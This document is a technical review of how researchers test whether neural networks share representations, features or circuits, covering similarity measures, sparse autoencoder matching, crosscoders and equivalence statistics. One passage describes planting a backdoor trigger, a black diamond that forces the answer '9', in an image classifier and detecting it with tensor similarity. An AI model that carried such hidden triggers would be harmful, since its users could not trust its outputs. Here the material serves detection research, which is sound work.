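In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from text and others from images. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and supported it with similarity scores that rose with model capability.

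Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. They gave the language models captions and the vision models the 1,024 matching images. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
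| mKNN, 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Width and depth accounted for most of the trend in CKA, but the trend in neighbor overlap remained after correcting for them. A version of CKA that responds only to distances between very close inputs showed no alignment beyond chance for most pairs. The models' representations therefore matched in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how close those neighbors were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The 204 pairs include only 12 language models from three families, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 204 independent pairs.

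*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the shared structure is only local. mKNN differs from CKA both in being local and in ignoring distances. To separate these two properties, the paper introduces a measure that spans the whole dataset but still ignores distances. It takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and calculates the share of links that the two trees have in common. After calibration, this overlap rose with model capability, much as mKNN did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

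You et al. then gave each shared link or neighbor less weight the more the two models disagreed about the distance. At a setting where a 10% disagreement cuts the weight to 0.39, alignment fell to 39% of its original value for neighbors and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times as strict, it fell to about 6% for both. The rise in alignment with model capability also flattened. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales, but much less on distances.

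The tree is a weaker test of global structure than it appears. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a reply from October, finds that tree overlap mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbors. This is expected because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up more than half of the tree.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the local result, a link between language ability and neighbor overlap, weakens greatly when the comparison set grows from about a thousand inputs to a million. *From Plato to Aristotle* attributes the fall in overlap at least partly to the fixed number of neighbors, since the ten nearest of a million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. Anyone who claims that two models share representations should therefore report the measure, the number of neighbors and the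 number of inputs.

### A calibrated score does not establish equivalence

Calibration tests only the null hypothesis of no relationship. This hypothesis was rejected for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, under both CKA and mKNN, and most pairs had the lowest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. These rejections are not enough to conclude that an image classifier and a language model have the same mechanism.

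Beating a stricter baseline supports the somewhat stronger claim that the resemblance between models comes from training, although that resemblance can still be far from complete. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares the structure shared by 162 trained models with the structure those models share with image pixels and untrained networks. Trained models averaged 0.196 on its universality score, while pixels averaged 0.031, close to random noise.

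The size of the calibrated score also cannot establish whether two models share a mechanism. Gröger and colleagues note that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale, so a calibrated CKA of 0.4 does not mean that two models are 40% the same.

### A test against the similarity between seeds

A team that trains several runs of each recipe can compare the similarity between recipes with the similarity between runs of the same recipe, as in the resampling test outlined earlier. If runs of the same recipe have a similarity of 0.82, a score of 0.79 between recipes is close to the highest that could be expected. If they have a similarity of 0.98, the same 0.79 shows a clear difference.

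Let S_AA and S_BB be the average similarity between runs of the same recipe, and S_AB the average between runs of different recipes. The shortfalls are S_AA − S_AB and S_BB − S_AB. The null hypothesis is that at least one shortfall is δ or more:

H₀: S_AA − S_AB ≥ δ or S_BB − S_AB ≥ δ.

The team rejects the null hypothesis if the upper end of each shortfall's 90% interval is below δ. As in TOST, neither test needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

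Suppose the averages are 0.82 within A, 0.80 within B and 0.79 between them, and the margin is 0.05. The shortfalls are then 0.03 and 0.01. Suppose also that some runs tend to score higher than others with all their partners, that this variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.02, and that other noise is negligible. The standard error of each shortfall is then √(2 × 0.02² / n) for n runs per recipe. With five runs per recipe, the upper end of the confidence interval for A's shortfall is 0.054, which is above the margin, so the data do not support equivalence. With ten, it falls to 0.046, and they do. The run-count formula for TOST also applies under these assumptions, so a margin of 0.02 would require about 18 runs per recipe for 80% power if both true shortfalls were zero.

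One model's shortfall can be negative, as when runs of B resemble A more than they resemble each other. CKA and mKNN can each replace k in the formula for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between output distributions described earlier. The two shortfalls then add up to the MMD, which is never negative. So if B's shortfall is negative, A's must be positive and at least as large in magnitude, and a team that checked only B would miss it.

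Several choices can hide a real shortfall:

- **Width.** With 1,024 inputs, unrelated runs of a recipe with width 768 have a CKA of about 0.43, but one of those runs and an unrelated model of width 3,072 score about 0.57. Raw CKA would favor the comparison between recipes, so the team needs calibrated scores, a corrected version of CKA, or far more inputs than columns.
- **Layers.** If the team compares matching layers within a recipe but searches for the best match between recipes, the search inflates only S_AB.
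- **Inputs.** The intervals above cover variation between runs, on one set of inputs. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares image networks with human brain scans, shows how much this can leave out. In one brain area the scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 between seeds, but the choice of images alone gave an interval of −0.014 to 0.004 for the difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks.

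As before, δ should be well below the shortfall between recipes known to use different algorithms, and the ceiling has to be reasonably high.

It also helps to know whether a similarity measure reflects anything important about the models. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes how ReSi, a benchmark for similarity measures, checks this. Among models that differ only in their seed, ReSi tests whether pairs with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy and predictions.

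### The Congruity algorithm

Sun and Toneva address the missing scale differently, with an algorithm called Congruity that compares the distance between two models with the distance between altered copies of a single model. It rests on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Congruity generates some by changing parts of a model that do not affect its behavior on the task.

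For models h₁ and h₂, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set a counter s to zero.
2. In each of n rounds, generate two variants of h₁ and two of h₂.
3. Add 1 to s if the first variant of h₁ is at least as close to the other variant of h₁ as it is to the first variant of h₂.
4. Add 1 to s if the same holds with the roles of h₁ and h₂ exchanged.
5. After n rounds, return 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The algorithm measures the distance between two models' representations by finding the linear map that best turns one model's representations into the other's without magnifying them, then recording the remaining error. It does this in both directions and keeps the larger error.

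Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of adding 1 in steps 3 and 4. In the long run, the score is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|. If the variants of the two models are interchangeable, each probability is one-half and the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own model's variants than to the other model's, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

The formula has a flaw, because p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 also give a score of 1. This could happen if the variants of h₁ form a tight cluster and those of h₂ are scattered around it. Each variant of h₁ would be closest to another variant of h₁, and so would be easy to identify, but each variant of h₂ would be closer to h₁ than to any other variant of h₂. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal this.

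Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose workings they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four begin by sorting the list, and two look for duplicates by counting or comparing. They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and produced 100 variants of it, with 2 to 6 layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. They trained each variant to respond to internal interventions as the original did. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so the algorithms could not be told apart by accuracy.

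Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The intermediate value of 0.43 suggests that the score can reflect partial similarity, in this case a shared first step.

To compare GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect-object identification, Sun and Toneva generated ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the known circuit with outputs from a sentence with the two names swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which matches earlier circuit studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one across the Pythia models. However, Pythia-160M scored relatively high with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, for reasons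 that remain unclear.

### Which null hypothesis Congruity tests

Sun and Toneva's null hypothesis is that "the two models do not share the same interpretation", which correctly makes sameness the claim that needs evidence. They calculate a 95% interval for the score from 20 bootstrap samples. But an interval can reject that null only if some score separates models that share an interpretation from models that don't, and the null includes no such threshold. An interval that excludes zero shows only that the models are not perfectly distinguishable, which is close to rejecting "no relationship".

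In their conference slides, Sun and Toneva define models as congruent if one "cannot reliably tell the difference" between their representations. Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, and this problem is worse here than in an ordinary test because noise moves the score toward sameness. If the distances were pure noise, p₁ and p₂ would both be one-half and the expected result would be perfect congruity. The low score between GPT-2 and Pythia is therefore an important part of the evidence, since it shows that the method could detect a difference on this task.

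In an equivalence version, researchers would fix a margin δ and claim sameness only if the lower end of the interval for congruity is above 1 − δ. This would require many rounds, because with ten rounds of independent comparisons, two identical models would score about 0.82 on average due to chance alone.

Sun and Toneva also prove two bounds on how far apart two algorithms can be, and these show why representations are better at revealing differences than at establishing sameness. Write D for the distance between the algorithms' sets of implementations, r for the distance between the models' representations, and κ₁ and κ₂ for the greatest distance between two implementations of each algorithm. Leaving aside approximation errors,

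r / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r,

where L limits how much representations can change when the circuit changes. A large r forces D to be large. A small r still allows D to be as large as κ₁ + κ₂, and for an algorithm that networks can implement in many ways, that may be very large.

### Can variants replace independently trained models?

The variants of the hand-coded algorithms differed in size and weights, much as separately trained models do, whereas the GPT-2 and Pythia variants kept all their original weights and differed only in the outputs of some heads. The success of the experiment on hand-coded algorithms therefore does not validate the variants used for GPT-2 and Pythia.

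The congruity score depends on the strength of the intervention as well as on the mechanism. For example, suppose two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds use the same circuit. If replacing the unused heads' outputs changes the representations only slightly, each model's variants will be closer to each other than to the other model, and congruity will be near zero despite the shared circuit. If the replacements change the representations drastically, variants of very different models may become hard to tell apart. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of intervention determines the level at which the algorithm compares two models. They also prove that some such choice is unavoidable, because without a fixed level of description any two models with the same outputs would count as equivalent.

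A useful check would be to run Congruity on models that differ only in their random seed, such as the ten Pythia runs available at each of five sizes. This would show what scores the method gives when the training recipe is identical.

For a claim about recipes, a team could replace the variants with independent runs. Then p₁ becomes the probability that two runs of recipe A are closer to each other than one of them is to a run of recipe B. This version of the within-recipe comparison uses only the order of the distances. It has the same drawback as any margin scaled to seed variation. If runs of the same recipe are almost identical, even a trivial difference between recipes will give probabilities near 1 and a congruity near zero.

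### Comparing weights with tensor similarity

CKA, mKNN and Congruity all depend on the inputs that the team chooses. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure that needs no inputs, developed for *multilinear* networks. These networks multiply linear functions of their input together instead of using the usual nonlinear functions, so each output is a polynomial in the input.

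The coefficients of a polynomial determine its value everywhere. For each network, the method collects them in an array called a tensor, after averaging over different orders of the same factors. If one network computes x₁ × x₂ and another computes x₂ × x₁, an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights that select the two factors finds no similarity, but the averaged tensors are identical. *Tensor similarity* is a cosine between these arrays:

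sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).

The inner product is the average product of the two networks' outputs over normally distributed inputs, and a formula gives this average exactly from the weights. The score is 1 if and only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a hidden behavior, or *backdoor*. They trained an image classifier to recognize house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labeled them all "9". The classifier learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. For each measure, they calculated the average similarity between models saved on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity between models saved on opposite sides. A larger gap means the measure detects the change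 more clearly.

| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Output comparisons showed the change most clearly, but only to someone who already knew about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge and located it in the correct output.

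A score below 1 is harder to interpret because it averages over random inputs that look nothing like photographs or text. Two networks with a similarity of 0.99 could still differ substantially on the small set of inputs that people use. A team would need to set a margin below 1 and show that differences within it are harmless on real inputs. The method also excludes nearly all current language models, because they are not multilinear. The largest test so far used a two-layer transformer built for the purpose.

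A score of 1 covers every input, including untested prompts, but it does not show that two networks share a mechanism, meaning an internal process. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues deliberately made the score independent of how a network arranges its computation, so two networks that reach the same polynomial through different intermediate steps also score 1. When applied to whole networks, the score is a complete comparison of their behavior. Comparing mechanisms would require applying it to corresponding parts of the two networks, which they leave for future work.

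## Evidence from matched features

A similarity score for a whole layer can be high even if one model lacks a direction that a circuit depends on. For a finer comparison, researchers list the features of each model and look for pairs that seem to be the same. A claim that two models share 70% of their features depends heavily on how researchers extract the features and what they count as a match.

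The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ.

Each feature j has a unit-length *decoder direction* dⱼ and an activation zⱼ that is zero on most inputs. Its *encoder direction* determines how strongly it responds to each input. The common TopK design keeps only the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Two SAEs trained on the same language model with different seeds can learn different features.

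### Matching features by direction

The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one SAE has no special connection with feature 12 in another. When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, researchers usually compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired features with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature exactly one partner and maximizes the total similarity. They paired decoder directions and encoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a looser rule that counts a feature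 as reappearing if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any decoder direction in the other SAE.

The 0.7 threshold is a convention, and it allows matches between directions up to 46 degrees apart. The rest of the matching rule can affect the share of matched features even more. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of features had a match under a rule like the looser one, but only 1.7% did under the stricter one.

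### Matching features of different models

Decoder directions from two different models are not comparable, for the same reasons that individual neurons are not. Researchers therefore match such features by when they activate. They run both models on the same text and give feature i of model A the score

rᵢ = maxⱼ corr(zᵢ, z′ⱼ),

where z′ⱼ is the activation of feature j in model B. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features in this way for pairs of language models that divide text into the same tokens.

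Matching each feature to the most correlated feature in the other model gives every feature a partner, however weak the correlation. With tens of thousands of candidates, the highest correlation can be substantial by chance, especially for features that rarely fire. For example, if two features each fire only on the same single token of the test text, their correlation is 1.

A team can measure what chance produces by shuffling:

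1. Divide the text into passages of equal length, and line up model A's activations on each passage with model B's activations on a random other passage.
2. Search all of model B's features again for the best match to each feature of A.
3. Repeat many times, and count how often the shuffled best match is at least as good as the real one.

Shuffling whole passages preserves the tendency of features to fire on neighboring tokens. As with whole-layer scores, the search for matching features has to be repeated in every shuffle, or the baseline will be too low.

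Lan and colleagues used shuffling for a different purpose, to test whether the decoder directions of features matched by activation had more similar geometry than those of randomly paired features. This test can reject the null hypothesis of no relationship, but it does not show how many features have a real counterpart. They also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens, and pairs with no keyword in common, so the result applies only to the remaining pairs.

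Chance matches are a smaller problem for decoder directions. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest match to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with it. Real dictionaries are not random, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries. This keeps the angles within the rotated dictionary but destroys any correspondence with the other. After rotation, no pairing reached a cosine of 0.7.

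### Dictionaries trained on both models

A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary for two models, so no matching is needed afterwards. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder direction for each model, dᴬ and dᴮ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, classify features by

‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖),

which is near 1 for a feature exclusive to A, near 0 for one exclusive to B and near 0.5 for a shared one.

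The training loss can bias this measure in either direction. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared a small Google model before and after chat training, using a crosscoder with the penalty z(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖). This penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive features that fire together, so training may split a shared feature in two. Training can also shrink a weak direction in one model to zero. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model failed a check for these problems.

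Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the opposite bias: crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a feature reduces the loss more when it helps to reconstruct both models. In their comparison of a Llama and a Qwen model, even the 500 features most biased toward Llama had an average score of 0.89, where a fully exclusive feature would score 1.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, imposed alignment more directly. They trained an encoder and a decoder for each of three vision models, and required the feature activations computed from any one model to reconstruct the activations of all three. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such methods align concepts only by index, while each model keeps its own version of each concept. Training also rewards alignment, so a count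 of shared features means little as evidence of sameness without the count that the same method gives for models known to differ.

### How many features reappear with a new seed

Several teams have trained SAEs repeatedly on one unchanged model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest dictionary, with 15 features, to sort the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into types of reasoning step.

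| Study | Model | Features per SAE | SAEs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 2 | 42% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 96 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3 | 64% matched in both other SAEs |
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | 5 | 93% matched on average |

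Dictionary size explains part of the pattern. Larger dictionaries overlapped less when Paulo and Belrose varied size on a single model. The studies also differ in matching rule and training, and Venhoff and colleagues averaged activations over whole sentences, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. Other settings can matter as much. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the stable share fell from 64% with 64 active features per token to 3% with 256.

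Reproducibility is probably lower than the first four rows suggest, because those SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Lim and colleagues note that a shared order likely makes features easier to match.

Gerasimov and colleagues used the 96 SAEs to estimate each feature's probability of reappearing. The average was 75%, but about 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Two SAEs cannot separate these groups because they give only one comparison per feature.

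The unstable features still had something in common across seeds, since two SAEs can describe the same region of activation space with different features. For example, three perpendicular directions span a space that also contains a direction equally far from all of them. Its cosine with each is 0.58, so it would match none of them at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane about a quarter of the time.

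In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE spanned a subspace that described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as those features' own subspace did. These subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of unrelated directions, so partial overlap alone would be weak evidence. The result supports a claim that the unstable features of the two SAEs span nearly the same subspace, but not that the individual features are the same.

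### Instability that comes from the SAE

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that mattered most to the model's predictions were the hardest to find again, though they should be the easiest. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another SAE.

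Delisle and Tan traced the mismatches between seeds to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few dimensions at certain tokens. These values can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. Because TopK SAE training does not penalize large activations, many combinations of features reconstruct that direction equally well, and each seed leads to a different one. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The language models had not changed, so the earlier mismatches were not evidence about how those models work.

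Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all dictionary features had a match. The reversal mainly affects the top of the ranking. Across all features, more important ones were slightly more reproducible, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the information GPT-2 uses for prediction.

### Separating the SAE from the model

If two models share 40% of their features, the other 60% may reflect a difference between the models or between the SAEs. A team can tell only by first comparing SAEs trained on the same model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this when comparing Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model of a different architecture. They gave each Pythia feature its best-match activation correlation and averaged the results:

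- 0.81 with a new SAE trained on the same Pythia model
- 0.76 with a Pythia model trained from another seed
- 0.74 with Mamba

Most of the shortfall from 1 appeared when only the SAE changed. A new model seed lowered the average by another 0.05, and the new architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. That small final drop gives some support to a claim of similarity, but it comes from one model of each kind, and the search favored Mamba, whose 24 layers gave each feature twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12.

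To support a claim about training recipes, a team should train several models with each recipe and several SAEs on each model. It can then use the previous section's test to compare the similarity of models from different recipes with the similarity of models from the same recipe. Extra SAEs reduce the noise in each model's score, but the sample size is still the number of models.

Correcting for SAE instability by dividing the similarity between models by the similarity between SAEs of one model can badly overstate how much the models share. Suppose each model has equal numbers of easy features, which every SAE finds, and hard features, which an SAE finds 20% of the time. Two SAEs on the same model would share 87% of their features. If two models have the same easy features but entirely different hard ones, SAEs on the two models would share 83%. The ratio is 96%, although the models share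 only half of their features. The hard features have little effect on either figure because SAEs seldom find them.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

A shared mechanism requires more than matching directions, since the features must also do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs in each of three settings. Li removed one feature's contribution from a layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change δ₁ in the model's output. Removing the matched feature from another SAE gave a second change, δ₂. The output error is

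ε = Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖²,

summed over 500 images. A pair passed if ε was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Each setting had 2,560 pairs.

| Setting | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% | 33% |
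| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 79% | 70% | 58% |

Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 11% to 41% of the pairs with cosines that high failed. When Li shuffled the matches among features, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so a pair is very unlikely to pass by chance.

The geometry explains why 0.7 is too lenient. At the layer where the SAE operates, the same error formula gives

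1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall activation sizes. For given cosines, the smallest possible value is 1 − c²ρ². If the decoder cosine is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even when the features fire in perfect proportion. An error of 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87.

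This layer error correctly predicted the output result for about 99% of pairs, and it requires much less computation. It can still miss differences that later layers amplify. For example, one pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

### An equivalence test for one feature

Li's limit of 0.25 is a margin, and Li fixed it before measuring the three settings. The pass rule compares only the estimated error with the limit, so a pair can pass by luck. An equivalence test would use

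H₀: ε ≥ 0.25, against H₁: ε < 0.25,

and support sameness only if the upper end of a 90% interval, from resampling the images, is below 0.25.

The features should also pass the test in both directions. If the second feature has half the effect of the first, the error is 0.25 when normalized by the first feature's effect (ε) but 1 when normalized by the second's. A claim that the features are interchangeable needs both errors to be below the margin. As in TOST, both tests must pass, so they need no correction for multiple comparisons.

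Two language models have different activations but can share a vocabulary, so a team can compare how removing each matched feature changes the log probability of the correct next token. Suppose that removal lowers it by an average of 0.30 in model A and 0.27 in model B, and that the team treats average effects as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.06. If the difference between the two effects has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, 400 prompts give a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.063, which extends just past the margin and so doesn't establish equivalence. If 900 prompts gave the same averages and standard deviation, the interval would run from 0.008 to 0.052, which is within the margin and supports equivalence.

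Two features can have the same average effect but different functions. If one feature lowers the log probability by 0.6 on half the prompts and the other does so on the remaining half, both average 0.3, but the prompt-by-prompt error ε is 2, eight times Li's limit. The team should therefore test ε as well as the average.

Three further precautions matter:

- **Separate data.** If the team picks the best match and tests its effect on the same prompts, the search will make the pair look more alike than it is.
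- **A real effect.** Two features that do nothing are equivalent within any fixed margin. The team should first show that removing each one has a clear effect.
- **Relevant inputs.** A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 barely changes an average over all text. The team should measure effects on inputs where either feature fires, because using only the first feature's inputs would miss anything extra that the second one does.

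For a claim about recipes, the team has to find and test the feature in each of several training runs.

### Claims that most features are shared

"Most features are shared" is a claim about a proportion, so it needs a lower confidence bound above 50%. Testing thousands of features adds a complication, because some will pass by mistake. If M features each undergo a test at the 5% level and S are truly equivalent, the expected number of passes is at most S + 0.05(M − S). With R passes, a cautious estimate of S is therefore

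(R − 0.05M) / 0.95.

If 8,400 of 16,384 features pass, the raw share is 51%, but the corrected share is 49%. The team should also report how many features differed significantly and how many had inconclusive results.

A team that names 20 features in advance and claims that all of them are shared needs no correction for multiple testing because, as in TOST, every test must pass. Correction is needed when a team searches thousands of features and names the ones that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false claims among the named features to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of the M tested features from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iq/M, and accepts the features up to that rank.

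These corrections do not account for variation between runs, because all the features in one dictionary come from the same SAE and the same model. Li's intervals come from resampling features while keeping the trained SAEs fixed, so they apply only to those SAEs. A claim about more than those SAEs requires resampling whole runs. For a single feature chosen in advance, the team can use the exact binomial bounds.

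Including or excluding rare features can greatly change the percentage that are shared. Lim and colleagues required a feature to fire at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. With 256 active features per token, only 21% of features did, so the stable share was 3% of all features but 16% of those that fired often enough. Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty raised strict sharing in Pythia-70M from under 2% to about 35% of the features still in use, but in one comparison it also cut the number in use from 16,384 to about 1,700. At those rates, the number of shared features would rise only from at most about 330 to about 600.

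A team can also weight features by how often they fire. Suppose each of 2,000 common features fires 50 times as often as each of 8,000 rare ones, and 90% of the common features are shared but only 30% of the rare ones. Then 42% of features are shared, and they account for 86% of all firings. The 86% figure describes typical text better, but the 42% figure is more relevant to someone looking for a hidden trigger, which may depend on a feature that almost never fires.

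## Evidence from circuits and interventions

A feature is only one part of a computation. A circuit claim specifies which components carry out a task, and researchers test it by changing those components' activations and measuring how the output changes. This is the most direct evidence about mechanism. But most comparisons of circuits count shared components or find that a few attention heads are enough to perform the task in both models, and neither result establishes that the models share a mechanism.

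### How the universality claim developed

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, an idea now known as the universality hypothesis. They found that the early layers of many image models contain the same kinds of detectors, such as units that respond to curves, and that similar circuits compute them. They reported matching examples but did not estimate how often circuits recur.

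Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the hypothesis on tasks simple enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. Each task used a mathematical group, a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Given two operations a and b, the network had to predict the single operation ab that has the same effect as both together. The algorithm they found has three steps:

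1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, add up the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The sum is largest when c = ab.

Each group has several basic families of matrices, and a network can use any combination that identifies the answer. Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, for a total of 56 networks, and also ran 50 seeds of one architecture on the 120 reorderings. They concluded that every network used this algorithm, but that networks trained from different seeds differed in which matrix families they learned and how many. They called this evidence for weak universality but against the strong form, in which models share particular features and circuits.

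The evidence for the shared algorithm consists mostly of averages over four seeds. In most settings, the loss stayed very low after removing the parts of the network that the algorithm doesn't use. For transformers trained on one group of 118 operations, however, the average loss rose from almost zero to 0.26, so at least one of those runs probably relied on something else as well. Even if all four runs had used the algorithm, the lower bound on the share of runs that use it would be only 0.47.

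Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for naming an object's color shared about 78% of their attention heads. Both circuits are in the same model, so this result is not evidence that different models share a circuit.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. They estimated how much corrupting each connection would change the model's performance, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of that performance. The same types of head appeared after similar amounts of training at every size. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Later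 in training, some heads lost a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

All of these models come from one family, so the result supports recurrence across sizes within that family. The 80% rule also allows differences in the part of the performance that the circuit does not explain. Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, hurt GPT-2 on indirect-object identification by suppressing the correct name but help Pythia by suppressing the wrong one. These heads would match in a comparison based only on component types. The Congruity scores described earlier also separated the two families on this task.

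### Why counting shared heads misleads

The first published circuit for indirect-object identification contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Two sets of 26 heads chosen at random would share

26 × 26 / 144 = 4.7

heads on average, and nine or more about 2% of the time. The expected overlap grows with the square of the circuit's size, so two random sets of 72 heads would share 36.

Random sets are also too weak a baseline. Models use some heads for many tasks, as the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium suggests, so a search for important heads will tend to find them whatever the task. A team comparing two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning, should therefore also measure the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks.

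Between separately trained models, an overlap in head numbers means almost nothing. If someone swaps two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, so a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. He and colleagues searched five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained with one recipe from different seeds, for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in indirect-object identification. Each model needed two heads. By layer and head number, they were:

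- 10.10 and 8.4
- 10.7 and 8.0
- 10.5 and 8.7
- 10.0 and 8.6
- 9.0 and 8.7

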